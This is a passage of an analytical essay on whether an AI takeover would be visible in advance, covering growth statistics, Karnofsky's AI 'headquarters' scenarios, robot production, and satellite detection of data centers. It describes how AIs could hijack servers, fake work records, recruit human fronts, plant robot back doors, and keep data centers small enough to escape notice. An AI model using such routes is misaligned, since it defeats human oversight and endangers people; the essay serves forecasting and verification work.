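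Kokotajlo gives several reasons why *b* could be the shorter delay. To speed up the world economy, companies have to design and test products and robots, then build factories to mass-produce them. Wars and political struggles are often quicker. AI also has to be cheaper than people before it replaces them in many jobs, whereas a single system costing a million dollars a day might be enough to run a political faction from behind the scenes. At first, an AI may only have to persuade powerful people that its safety training worked and that those calling for further safeguards are paranoid, which some respected humans would already be saying. A government might also keep its best AI secret during a cold war, in which case it would do little for growth.

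He accepts that the point of no return could come when growth speeds up, or years later, and he calls Christiano's scenarios plausible as well. He claims only that growth is a noisy guide, and that anyone who expects growth and danger to arrive together has to show that the relevant abilities and delays are similar. This objection succeeds against a confident prediction of warning, but it doesn't show that the point of no return will probably come before growth speeds up. His case for that depends on how realistic the individual scenarios are.

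Kokotajlo considers the objection that there are many more ways to be economically useful than to cause a point of no return, so at least some extra growth should come first. He answers that speeding up growth noticeably might require automating something like 30 percent of human tasks, and that by then AI might well have learned enough to cause at least one kind of point of no return. The 30 percent is a guess, and his answer shows only that noticeable growth and a point of no return could come close together. He concedes that the market value of leading AI companies is a significantly better guide than world output, because investors can react before the technology has spread. His argument is therefore strongest against people waiting for growth statistics. It applies less to share prices, construction and other early traces, whose delays would have to be estimated separately.

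### European conquest as a precedent

Kokotajlo uses the rise of the European empires as a historical example. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, dominated the oceans and held forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. In the data he used, world output was still on roughly the path it had followed since antiquity. The Industrial Revolution is conventionally dated from 1760, and growth picked up strongly around 1850. So for many peoples outside Europe, something like a point of no return had passed before economic growth accelerated.

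The conquests could also be very fast, as Kokotajlo (2020) describes in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. By the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and 80,000 to 200,000 local allies. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168 soldiers in 1532 and captured its emperor by ambush. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, usually against larger forces and sometimes against enemies with more cannons. Kokotajlo attributes these successes to a modest technological lead combined with better strategy and diplomacy. He notes that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. After readers stressed the role of disease, he added that such conquests might need times of chaos, but he withdrew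 this after reading three long histories.

The sharpest criticism of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* came in the comments on its Effective Altruism Forum version, where one commenter argued that growth was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population grew by 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500, 0.39 percent a year from then to 1700, and 0.76 percent a year from 1700 to 1820. The commenter considered even the first rate, which doubles a population in 500 years, very fast by the standards of earlier history. Spain's growth accelerated less. Kokotajlo replied that he had chosen 1700 because it was the first date at which an observer might have recognized a new pattern of growth, and that the point of no return had already passed by then. He agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output. He also accepted that the history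 gave less support than he had thought to a large gap between growth and the point of no return.

The commenter translated the episode into modern terms: American output doubles in 15 years and then again in seven, and an observer doesn't conclude that growth has changed for good until the end of the seven-year doubling. In this version, the statistics contain an early sign of the change, but it is ambiguous until late.

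The example only partly supports the objection. Growth statistics would have given the Aztecs little warning, but the conflict was visible from the start, because Cortés arrived with horses and cannons and fought his way toward their capital. The Aztec emperor still received him, and the Incas let Pizarro approach because he said he came in peace. Both saw the newcomers but misjudged their intentions, so the precedent is better evidence that people can misread a visible threat than that a takeover can stay hidden.

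### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

Tom Davidson, a researcher who built an economic model of takeoff, distinguishes capability takeoff from impact takeoff, which Christiano's test treats as one. His *Takeoff speeds report* defines capability takeoff by how quickly AI's abilities improve as AI systems collectively approach and surpass human intelligence. Impact takeoff is the transition from AI having a significant effect on the world, such as adding about $5 trillion a year to world output, to AI transforming it on a scale comparable to the Industrial Revolution. He measures capability takeoff mainly by the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. His measures of impact takeoff include the time it takes for annual growth in world output to rise from 5 to 20 percent.

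Regulation and caution can spread the impact of a fast capability takeoff over decades. But the delay between capability and impact may also shrink as AI improves, so that impact rises faster than capability. In Davidson's extreme case, AI has almost no economic effect because of regulation until a misaligned AGI suddenly disempowers humanity by force. This is close to Yudkowsky's scenario and could happen even if progress in the laboratory were perfectly continuous.

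Physical bottlenecks could also keep enormous gains in AI's planning and research ability from raising output much. In Davidson's model, if buildings, machines and technology stay fixed, even unlimited cognitive labor raises output only about fourfold. Going from 100 billion to a trillion AGIs might therefore raise output by much less than a factor of two.

Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares Davidson's forecast to Mount Everest, whose face is continuous but too steep to ski down. Davidson expected AI to go from being able to do 20 percent of jobs, by value, to all of them in about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. His best guess was that, once or twice during the transition, output would double in a third or a quarter of the time the previous doubling took. He also gave more than a 20 percent chance that at some stage a doubling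 would take less than an eighth as long as the one before, such as under three years after one that took 24.

Davidson adds that economic figures are lagging indicators that may respond only long after dangerous capabilities exist. This lag matters more when AI progress is faster. One measure of progress is a model's task horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If the horizon of the best systems doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10). A statistic published a year late would then describe the effects of systems with about a tenth of the current horizon, or about three hours if the best systems can now manage 30-hour tasks.

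The delay is shorter for some figures. A number published three months late describes systems with a bit more than half the current horizon, and share prices respond within minutes. But if people also need 18 months to recognize a trace and agree on a response, as in the earlier example, the horizon grows 32-fold in that time. This calculation shows how old the information would be, but not how dangerous the newer systems are, because a horizon ten times longer doesn't make an AI ten times better at seizing power or ten times more useful to the economy.

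### The premise that continuity does not supply

The inference from gradual progress to a gradual, visible shift of control needs the premise that some recognizable effect of AI's growing power will become visible long enough before the point of no return for people to respond. The deadline *T* − *d* from the previous section applies to a trace that people can see immediately. If the trace becomes public only after a delay *l*, it has to occur by *T* − *d* − *l*. The premise could fail even if every AI ability improved continuously.

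One defense of the idea that gradual progress would make a takeover visible is economic. Christiano argues that the abilities that make AI dangerous are much the same as those that make it profitable, so companies will exploit them as soon as they can, and the results will reach markets before any system is strong enough to take over. Kokotajlo objects that if the strategically important abilities arrive together, AI may pass quickly from doing nothing important to doing everything, as in the classic fast takeoff, and if they arrive separately, the dangerous ones may come first. But the abilities could also arrive together in weak and expensive form and improve over several years, which is roughly what Christiano expects, and people would then have time to see what was coming. The economic defense remains plausible, but it depends on a forecast about delays that nobody can yet check, and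 on weaker AIs not hiding what they can do.

The other defense, which follows Lee, is physical. If an AI cannot win without its own factories, robots or data centers, it must build them before it wins, however its abilities developed. The defense therefore does not depend on continuous progress and would apply even if a laboratory produced a dangerous system overnight. It requires that the AI cannot borrow, rent or steal what it lacks, and that construction begins early enough for people to stop it.

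## Listing what an AI would have to build and what it could borrow

An AI trying to take control would need computers to run on, people or machines to act for it in the physical world, and electricity. The part of the objection about a buildout holds only if some of this has to be new. An AI that relied entirely on existing servers, workers and power stations would leave no construction sites to find.

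### Karnofsky's two scenarios

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes that AIs could borrow a great deal. He imagined AI systems that could do anything a person can do remotely from a computer and that coordinated to overthrow humanity. He thought they could win without being smarter than people, by outnumbering them and gathering more resources. He considered two cases, one in which people run huge numbers of AIs and one in which people run few.

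Karnofsky expected people to run huge numbers of AIs because doing so would be profitable. In his scenario, the company that develops the first such system starts hundreds of millions of copies, which do research and earn money. AIs then spread through the economy, where they take part in management decisions and perhaps operate cars, robots and military drones. They mostly behave well while they wait for a chance to act together. People have already built nearly everything the AIs need, but if the plan became obvious, people could attack or switch off the few places that house most of the servers. The AIs therefore need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", meaning property where they can safely run servers and factories, do research and make military equipment.

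He suggested several ways AIs could get a headquarters. They could win over human allies with money, valuable inventions, threats or promises of good treatment later, and these allies could rent servers and buy land in their own names. Because humans would officially own the headquarters, he thought the authorities might find the danger very hard to detect. AIs could also exploit security holes at the company that runs them and fake the evidence of their work, so that the company's own server farm became the headquarters. If they already operated many drones, they might defend a piece of territory, or make a deal with a government.

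Faking the work requires no purchases or construction, so the only traces might be in the company's own records. Buying land through allies leaves public traces. Karnofsky expected people to see eventually that AIs at a headquarters were seeking autonomy and gathering resources, but he thought the scale of the threat could stay ambiguous until the place was too dangerous to attack, as many small countries are today.

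In the version with few AIs, people are cautious and allow human-level AI only a tiny share of the world's computers. Karnofsky borrowed Carl Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." One AI hacks into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruits a few people, earns money, rents more servers and repeats. To outsiders this might look like a group of people renting servers for a trading business. Because this AI has to acquire almost all its computing, it leaves behind more rental contracts and payments than an AI that people have copied millions of times. It still doesn't need to build anything until it runs out of servers to rent.

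### How many AIs fit in a hidden site

Karnofsky's hundreds of millions come from a single division. He took his figures from a report by Cotra that used the human brain, among other things, to estimate the computing that a transformative AI would need. He assumed 10^30 arithmetic operations to train the system and 10^14 operations per second to run one copy. The computing used in training could therefore run one copy for

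10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds.

A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so this is roughly 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could use the same computers to run about 300 million copies for a year, a number equal to about 6 percent of the world's 5 billion working-age people. One reader asked whether a developer that had spent its budget on training could afford this. Karnofsky answered that investors who had risked money on a speculative project would probably put in at least as much again once it had worked. Another reader pointed out that an AI that keeps learning might have to keep spending a large part of its training cost, which would leave less for extra copies.

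An H100 could run about ten copies of Karnofsky's system at once, so 300 million copies would occupy about 30 million chips and draw about 30 gigawatts. Nobody could hide that, so a population of this size could exist only on computers that people had built for their own purposes. A secret headquarters would hold far fewer. The population of a 10-megawatt site depends on what one copy needs:

| What one copy needs | Copies on a 10-megawatt site |
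|---|---|
| A whole H100 | 10,000 |
| Karnofsky's 10^14 operations per second | 100,000 |
| 20 watts, the power use of a human brain | 500,000 |

No existing computer comes close to the brain's efficiency, so the last row describes future hardware. Karnofsky wrote that AIs could keep a huge population in a relatively small space, possibly underground. With chips like the H100, that population would be the size of a town or a city, far too small to rival humanity's. Still, 10,000 skilled AI workers running around the clock could staff a large intelligence agency or trading firm.

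### What has changed since 2022

Karnofsky's arithmetic assumed an arrival date of 2036, which he chose as an early estimate. He noted that a later arrival would mean more copies, and by the same reasoning an earlier one would mean fewer. In a 2026 post in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra wrote that AI was very close to being able to make at least some progress in AI research with no human researchers. If, for illustration, a system able to replace remote workers needed only 10^27 operations of training, the same division would give about 300,000 copies for a year.

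Karnofsky may also have underestimated the computing power each copy needs. In the 2024 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman compared the computing power of one H100 with that of a human brain. If each copy needs a whole H100, ten times Karnofsky's figure, there would be about 30,000 copies instead of 300,000. Karnofsky's argument from numbers would then be weaker for AI that arrives soon, though the number of copies could grow as their owners bought more chips.

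Karnofsky assumed that computing would be easy to rent, which was more true when he wrote than it is now. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 manufacturers made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and factories could easily switch to other designs. That spare capacity is gone, and Cotra has since described AI companies as already straining TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced chips. A few hundred servers are still easy to rent, but an AI that wanted a hundred thousand would be bidding against the largest companies in the world.

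Companies sell AI as widely as they can, so the world looks much more like his version with huge numbers of AIs than his version with few. The version with few could become relevant again if governments sharply restricted AI, perhaps after a warning shot.

### Why robots and factories might have to come first

Chips break, and so do the cooling pumps and power lines they depend on. An AI that cannot make these repairs will last only as long as people are willing to make them. Cotra started from this problem when she proposed the milestone of self-sufficient AI in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. Intelligence alone would not be enough to reach it, because people might never have installed the AIs in mines, power plants and chip factories. She also expects an ambiguous period in which robots do most of the work, people still do odd jobs, and nobody can tell whether the AIs could manage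 without human help.

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten. In a debate with Cotra, Lee put the chance of this happening within 20 years below 10 percent. His median estimate was 50 years, with a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

Lee's doubts come mainly from watching earlier robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small delivery robots brought people lunch, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company grew, but the robots did not spread as he expected, even though he knew of no technical breakthrough they still needed. Waymo's self-driving software handled 99 percent of cases about ten years ago, but it proved very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99 percent. Humanoid robots also wear out quickly. A prototype might cost a million dollars,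 run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body works for decades. Lee expected it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, durable machines.

Cotra answered that the robots' "brains" were probably holding them back more than their bodies. If so, the thousands of humanoids that factories already make could suddenly become useful with better AI. She also asked whether Lee would extrapolate a steady doubling of production, as people do for solar panels. Lee agreed that manufacturing becomes predictable once it starts, but said a robot whose elbow motor fails every week would not be worth making.

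They also disagreed about tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have but manuals don't contain. Lee suggested that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra expected that companies would already have trained AI on much of this knowledge, because automating the work is profitable, and that very capable systems would learn the rest by experiment. Lee accepted that people would try to automate the tasks that limit chip production. The remaining question was how quickly such training would cover thousands of obscure tasks in many countries, and neither had data on this. Cotra wanted someone to map how many workers and machines the whole chain uses.

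She mentioned another route, in which very intelligent AIs direct people to develop tiny self-replicating machines based on biology. If that worked, an AI might need a laboratory rather than the industry Lee expects it to need. Lee thought the machines might take decades to develop.

### How fast a robot industry could grow

Even if robots have to come first, the warning could be short if they multiply quickly. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, roughly estimates the speed in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). The paper predicts growth in three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold because workers would be about twice as productive, firms would be three times better run and perhaps twice as many people would do manual work. Robots then replace the workers and build more robots. Finally, microscopic machines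 do the building.

Forethought uses two methods to estimate how long it would take robots to double in number. The first starts from American manufacturing, which produces about $2.60 of value a year for each $5.40 of physical capital. Measured by value, it could therefore reproduce its own equipment in about two years, and AI management might cut this to one year or less. The second method is to calculate how long a robot takes to pay for itself. A worker costs $40,000 a year, and a robot would do three times as much by working day and night and twice as much again through higher productivity. A robot costing about $100,000 would therefore do $240,000 of work a year and earn back its cost in five months. The cost of new factories lengthens this to one or two years, and savings on human planning shorten it to about one. Forethought settles on a doubling time of around a year, although it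 gives a few years in one passage.

Fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots existed at the time. Reaching Lee's 100 million would take ten doublings, or ten years if each lasted a year. Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings, as producers learn. If it doubled after every three, the ten doublings would take about 5.4 years (3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.125). These estimates assume that robots can already do whatever human workers can.

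A forecast based on current factories has slower growth at the start. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but most buyers wanted them for research or marketing. The world's supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb, would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year even if nobody else used any. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think production of 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. Making 10 million a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory floor, or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take about 40,000 people, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000.

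These figures support Lee on humanoids, because a workforce of that size could not be kept secret, although the workers might believe they worked for an ordinary company. His argument is weaker for drones. Factories already make about 16 million a year, and after the invasion of Ukraine, production of small military drones began in artisan workshops and passed 2 million a year. An AI could equip a considerable force this way without building a large plant, but it would still need motors and chips from existing suppliers, and people to assemble the drones.

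Little is known about how much superhuman planning could shorten these times. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) says forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI might be but have hardly studied how difficult particular technologies are to build. It proposes that researchers choose a technology, specify how many AIs there are and what they can do, and estimate how long building it would take. The only public example Epoch AI could find is Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system, which an economy with abundant robot labor could double within weeks. Forethought's estimate of the maximum speed relies on a comparison with fruit flies, whose populations double in days, but Epoch AI calls such comparisons weak evidence about machines.

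Adding workers does not shorten every delay. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of engineers trying to make a robot factory more productive. They have to find an improvement, install it and test it, usually several times, and no number of extra engineers can double the output within ten minutes. Better tools, such as an accurate simulation of the production line, could speed this up, but someone has to develop them first. An AI that needed a large industry would therefore probably take years to build it, and people would see the factories even if governments welcomed them.

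### What robots could do in November 2026

Robots improved quickly in 2026, and the results favor Cotra on the question of brains. On November 10, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model, a type of AI that turns camera images and written instructions into movement. A Chinese news report, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), gives results for more than 200 tasks. Compared with the previous model, the success rate for closing a toolbox lid rose from 0 to 93 percent, for taking down a hanging mug from 29 to 75 percent, and for brushing rubbish into a dustpan from 0 to 52 percent.

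DeepMind also tried the system on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them, with 96 percent success. As 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out, DeepMind did not disclose how many trials it ran, how long they lasted or how fast the line moved. If the figure refers to single brackets, one in 25 went wrong, and a person would have to be there to correct it. This resembles Lee's prediction that machines will do 95 to 99 percent of a job while people do the rest.

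General-purpose language models have become good at controlling robots too. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the models operated a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practised a task five times, kept its notes, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 scenes across ten tasks and never failed at the toy piano, the abacus or fitting a part onto a cart from a conveyor. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43. But no model put any laundry in the washing machine, and in 90 attempts the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes an earlier Astra model using a cheap robot arm to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture, with very good results after five attempts.

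Robot software is also improving quickly. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, measures the odds that the best system will beat an older one. Those odds rose 2.4-fold in one year, then more than ninefold in the next three months. Playground adds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. In *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (2026), Lee compares the state of robotics to that of language models in 2020, when their potential was already clear to those who knew where to look, but useful agents were still five years away.

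These results leave Lee's point about bodies unresolved. A simulated robot has no motors to wear out, and a short trial on a production line shows little about repair bills over several years. Lee said in the debate that he would revise his forecast if humanoids became numerous, cheap and easy to repair faster than he expected. Progress in control software makes that more likely because it gives companies a reason to buy humanoids.

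### Ruling people and living without them

Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep robust control while still depending on people for important physical tasks. She also expects AI to master AI research before it masters chip and power production, so there could be years when AIs were very good at planning but had few machines of their own.

What an AI has to build varies with what it is trying to do at the time:

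| Aim | Computing and power | Labor | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive attempts to shut it down | Rented or hijacked servers, with their electricity | A few helpers, perhaps none | None |
| Hold control while people keep working | Mostly existing data centers and power grids | Tens of millions of people, already in their jobs | Weapons and security systems, which may already exist |
| Live without people | Its own supply of chips and electricity | None | Robots for every necessary task, many of them new |

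The need for robots and factories is strongest in the last row. An AI that wiped out humanity without caring about its own survival would not need to be self-sufficient.

The reply to Lee is most open to challenge in the middle row, because ruling people requires some means of making them obey. An AI with no army would have to acquire one, persuade an existing one to serve it or find a substitute. Karnofsky's substitutes include taking over other people's computer systems, developing biological weapons, and helping unwitting manufacturers to produce robots with hidden back doors. The back doors would let the AI use the robots as an army, and people could see the robots in every warehouse without knowing that an AI could control them. The Spanish conquest of Mexico, in which local allies made up most of the army, is a partial precedent for borrowing an army. But the allies had their own reasons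 to fight the Aztecs, and an AI would have to find human factions with comparable reasons to help it.

As Lee concedes, how much force the AI must create for itself therefore depends on what people have handed over. If people keep control of the armed forces and police, an AI has to obtain weapons or allies. Lee's objection then regains much of its strength, even though the AI could leave the mines and chip factories to human workers.

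### Whether people could still stop an AI that needs them

A defender of the objection can answer that people keep control as long as AIs need human electricians and technicians, because those people can stop working for the AIs. Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people were needed to sustain the current population of AIs, and Lee agreed. No conspiracy could secretly coerce that many people. Lee imagined a society in which AI makes the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces carry them out. He thought this could become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything. He also thought it would take far more than a thousand people, but he hoped people would not put up with it.

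People could stop an AI by withholding the supplies it depends on, and cutting off electricity would work fastest. A data center that loses grid power stops when its batteries and generators run out, usually within a few days. Withholding new chips would work much more slowly, because existing chips can run for years. Karnofsky also assumes that people could shut down the main server sites, which is why the AIs in his scenario need a headquarters.

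But people can use the veto only if they know there is something to stop and where it is. A technician repairing a pump at a site owned by a front entity has no reason to refuse. The workers who keep AI running mostly keep everything else running too, so a general strike at power plants would also cut off hospitals and water pumps. Shutting down every AI would become more expensive as companies and governments came to rely on them, and it might be unclear which systems were hostile. If AIs had spread across many sites, including other people's servers, closing one headquarters would not be enough.

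The number of people an AI needs will also fall as automation spreads. Cotra thinks the difference between needing a million people and needing a thousand is crucial, because AIs could perhaps bribe or coerce a thousand. She wants researchers to track the number over time. This would help them estimate how long the veto will last and roughly when hidden labor will become a practical alternative to robots.

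Dependence therefore delays the point of no return and gives people more time to notice traces, but it doesn't create any. Before spending anything on robots, an AI that feared the veto would have good reason to secure computing and electricity that no outsider could switch off. Those would be the riskiest items in the inventory to borrow for long, and the AI could begin with a single data center.

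## Estimating how visible a data center is

An AI that wanted computers nobody else could switch off would need a data center to house them, and analysts have spent several years learning to find and measure data centers from outside. Their results support the objection that a takeover would be visible well for the largest sites, which nobody could build without outsiders seeing them. The support weakens quickly for smaller sites. Even when outsiders know exactly where a data center is, they may know very little about who is using it.

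### What a satellite can photograph

Cooling equipment is the most revealing feature. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a modern rack of 72 Nvidia chips uses over 100 kilowatts in a cabinet a little over two meters tall, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Air conditioning alone cannot remove that much heat, so liquid carries it out of the rack and passes it to water. Machinery outside, usually on the roof or beside the building, then releases the heat into the air. Some sites use cooling towers, which evaporate part of the water, and others use air-cooled chillers, which are like huge refrigerators with fans on top.

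Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the research group's guide to finding and measuring AI data centers, lists two other features that help analysts tell a data center from a warehouse or factory. One is a row of backup diesel generators along the building. The other is a substation, which connects the site to the electricity grid and in the United States usually looks like a gray slab covered with boxes and cables. Some sites also have gas turbines, which analysts recognize by their round exhaust stacks. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), a study by a trained imagery analyst, adds that a large building surrounded only by trucks and loading bays is probably a warehouse.

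Construction is easier to follow than operation. The analyst divides it into eight stages: clearing the site, planning the data halls, laying foundations, erecting the steel frame, roofing, cladding, installing cooling and substations, and commissioning. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. Pictures of the foundations may show how many rows of racks the hall will hold, which satellites cannot see once the roof is on.

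After the site opens, its exterior changes little, and a full parking lot shows only that staff are there. Heat can reveal more. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests that infrared images could show whether a data center is in use, because its temperature may stay within a narrow range all day. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 takes thermal images at resolutions as fine as 3.5 meters, which should show useful detail on individual buildings. Moving fans are another sign that a data center is in use. In August 2026, Epoch AI judged in its *Satellite Explorer* that a building at Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, was operating, partly because its cooling fans had left colored motion marks in a satellite picture.

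### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI's researchers first identify the type of cooling unit in a picture, then count its fans and measure their diameter and the unit's floor area. Using the specifications of hundreds of products, they have worked out how much heat a unit with those features can remove. They then calculate

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

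IT power is the power the computing equipment can use. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the facility's total power capacity divided by its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others.

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From these the model estimates a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists the capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. The industry's standard conversions are 3 gallons a minute per cooling-tower ton and 4,396 watts per ton, so the permitted capacity is 144,480 / 3 × 4,396 watts, or about 212 megawatts. Cooling capacity lies between IT power and total power, which Epoch AI assumes differ by a factor of 1.2,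 so the building's IT power should be between about 175 and 210 megawatts.

To estimate the number of chips, the researchers divide IT power by the power one chip uses, including its share of the server and other equipment. They often have to guess the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time. In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI computing, argued that it is difficult to determine the number and type of chips, and the power they use, from satellite images. Epoch AI has since made good progress on estimating power, but information about chip type still comes mostly from other sources.

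The power estimates can distinguish a 10-megawatt site from a 100-megawatt one, although a unit's real capacity could be half or twice what the model predicts. Where Epoch AI had other figures for comparison, the model's estimates were 77 to 118 percent of those figures. Epoch AI had tuned the model on the same figures, however, which makes the agreement weaker evidence of accuracy. It expects about 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

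Identifying the wrong equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. Cooling equipment is barely visible on some other buildings. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as racks use more power.

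### Ajman and Colossus

The Federation of American Scientists study tested how well satellite images could verify companies' claims. One of its two cases was a 100-megawatt data center that Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a free satellite image from the day before confirmed this. In April 2025 the company said that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. The analyst acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 as the completion date for the first phase.

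A satellite image from May 2024, five months before Khazna announced anything, is more relevant to a quiet takeover. It shows two fenced construction yards and some white storage units on the site, but nothing that identifies the project as a data center.

The other case was Colossus, xAI's operating data center in Memphis, Tennessee. From a count of its cooling equipment, Epoch AI estimated a capacity of 200 to 500 megawatts; the announced capacity was 300. The substations allowed a closer estimate. The local utility had published an annotated satellite image giving 8 megawatts for an existing substation and 150 for a planned one. Later pictures showed a third substation about as large as the planned one, so Epoch AI inferred another 150 megawatts. This matched the utility's statement that it was building a substation to supply an additional 150. Without the utility's figures, Epoch AI would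 have had much less to compare the new substation with.

The gas turbines at Colossus are the study's best evidence that outsiders can detect something a company has not declared. xAI had permits for 15 temporary turbines, but by April 2025 aerial photographs from a flight commissioned for this purpose showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began dismantling the extra turbines. It received approval for 15 permanent ones by July, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

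Here people recognized a physical trace, complained and got a result within months, much as Lee would expect of neighbors and local officials. But it helped them greatly that they already knew where the site was, who owned it and how many turbines the permits allowed. A site owned by an unknown front entity would not attract the same scrutiny unless it also broke the terms of a permit.

Construction time limits how much warning a visible site can give before it opens. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that the sites it tracked were taking between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt. The first Colossus cluster reportedly took 122 days to build. If people needed 18 months to recognize a trace and agree on a response, as in the earlier example, a site built that quickly could run for more than a year before they acted, even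 if someone noticed it on the first day of construction.

### Checking a known site and finding an unknown one

Measuring a known data center is much easier than finding an unreported one. An analyst at the Federation of American Scientists doubts that satellite images are suitable for finding data centers from scratch. Even very large ones may look too much like other industrial buildings, which also makes the search hard to automate. Clouds and the price of recent high-resolution images add to the difficulty.

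Epoch AI's researchers usually learn of a data center from news reports, company announcements, social media or other databases, and only then look for it in overhead images. After reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county, saw a large area of freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found sites without a tip, such as Amazon and Microsoft data centers they came across while looking for one of Meta's buildings in Ohio. So close inspection of a small area can reveal unknown sites, especially where data centers cluster.

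A worldwide search would be harder. If a program examined a million large buildings and wrongly flagged one in a hundred, it would produce about 10,000 false candidates, and someone would have to check them by other means. By comparison, Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, though they probably missed some. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests combining satellite and aerial images with inspections of suspect sites. It also points to the suppliers of the many specialized components a data center needs besides chips, since these companies keep records.

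### How small a site can escape notice

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably detect data centers above 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. The paper is about enforcing an international agreement on AI, but detecting a hidden AI's data center poses the same physical problem.

Larger data centers are easier to spot because of their cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt site needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, though its machines would fit into about 2,000 square meters. An array of cooling towers looks odd beside such a small building, because only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have even one, compared with 43 percent of larger buildings. A one-megawatt site usually uses air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site of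 a tenth of a megawatt, or 100 H100-equivalents, fits in a 12-meter shipping container and uses cooling units like those on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

Electricity records also become less useful as data centers get smaller. A data center draws power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills and large hospitals also draw power around the clock. The United States has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites, with capacities of up to 500 megawatts. A utility would see a new 10-megawatt customer but could not tell from the load alone that it was running AI. A 0.1-megawatt data center would be one of millions of mid-size commercial customers.

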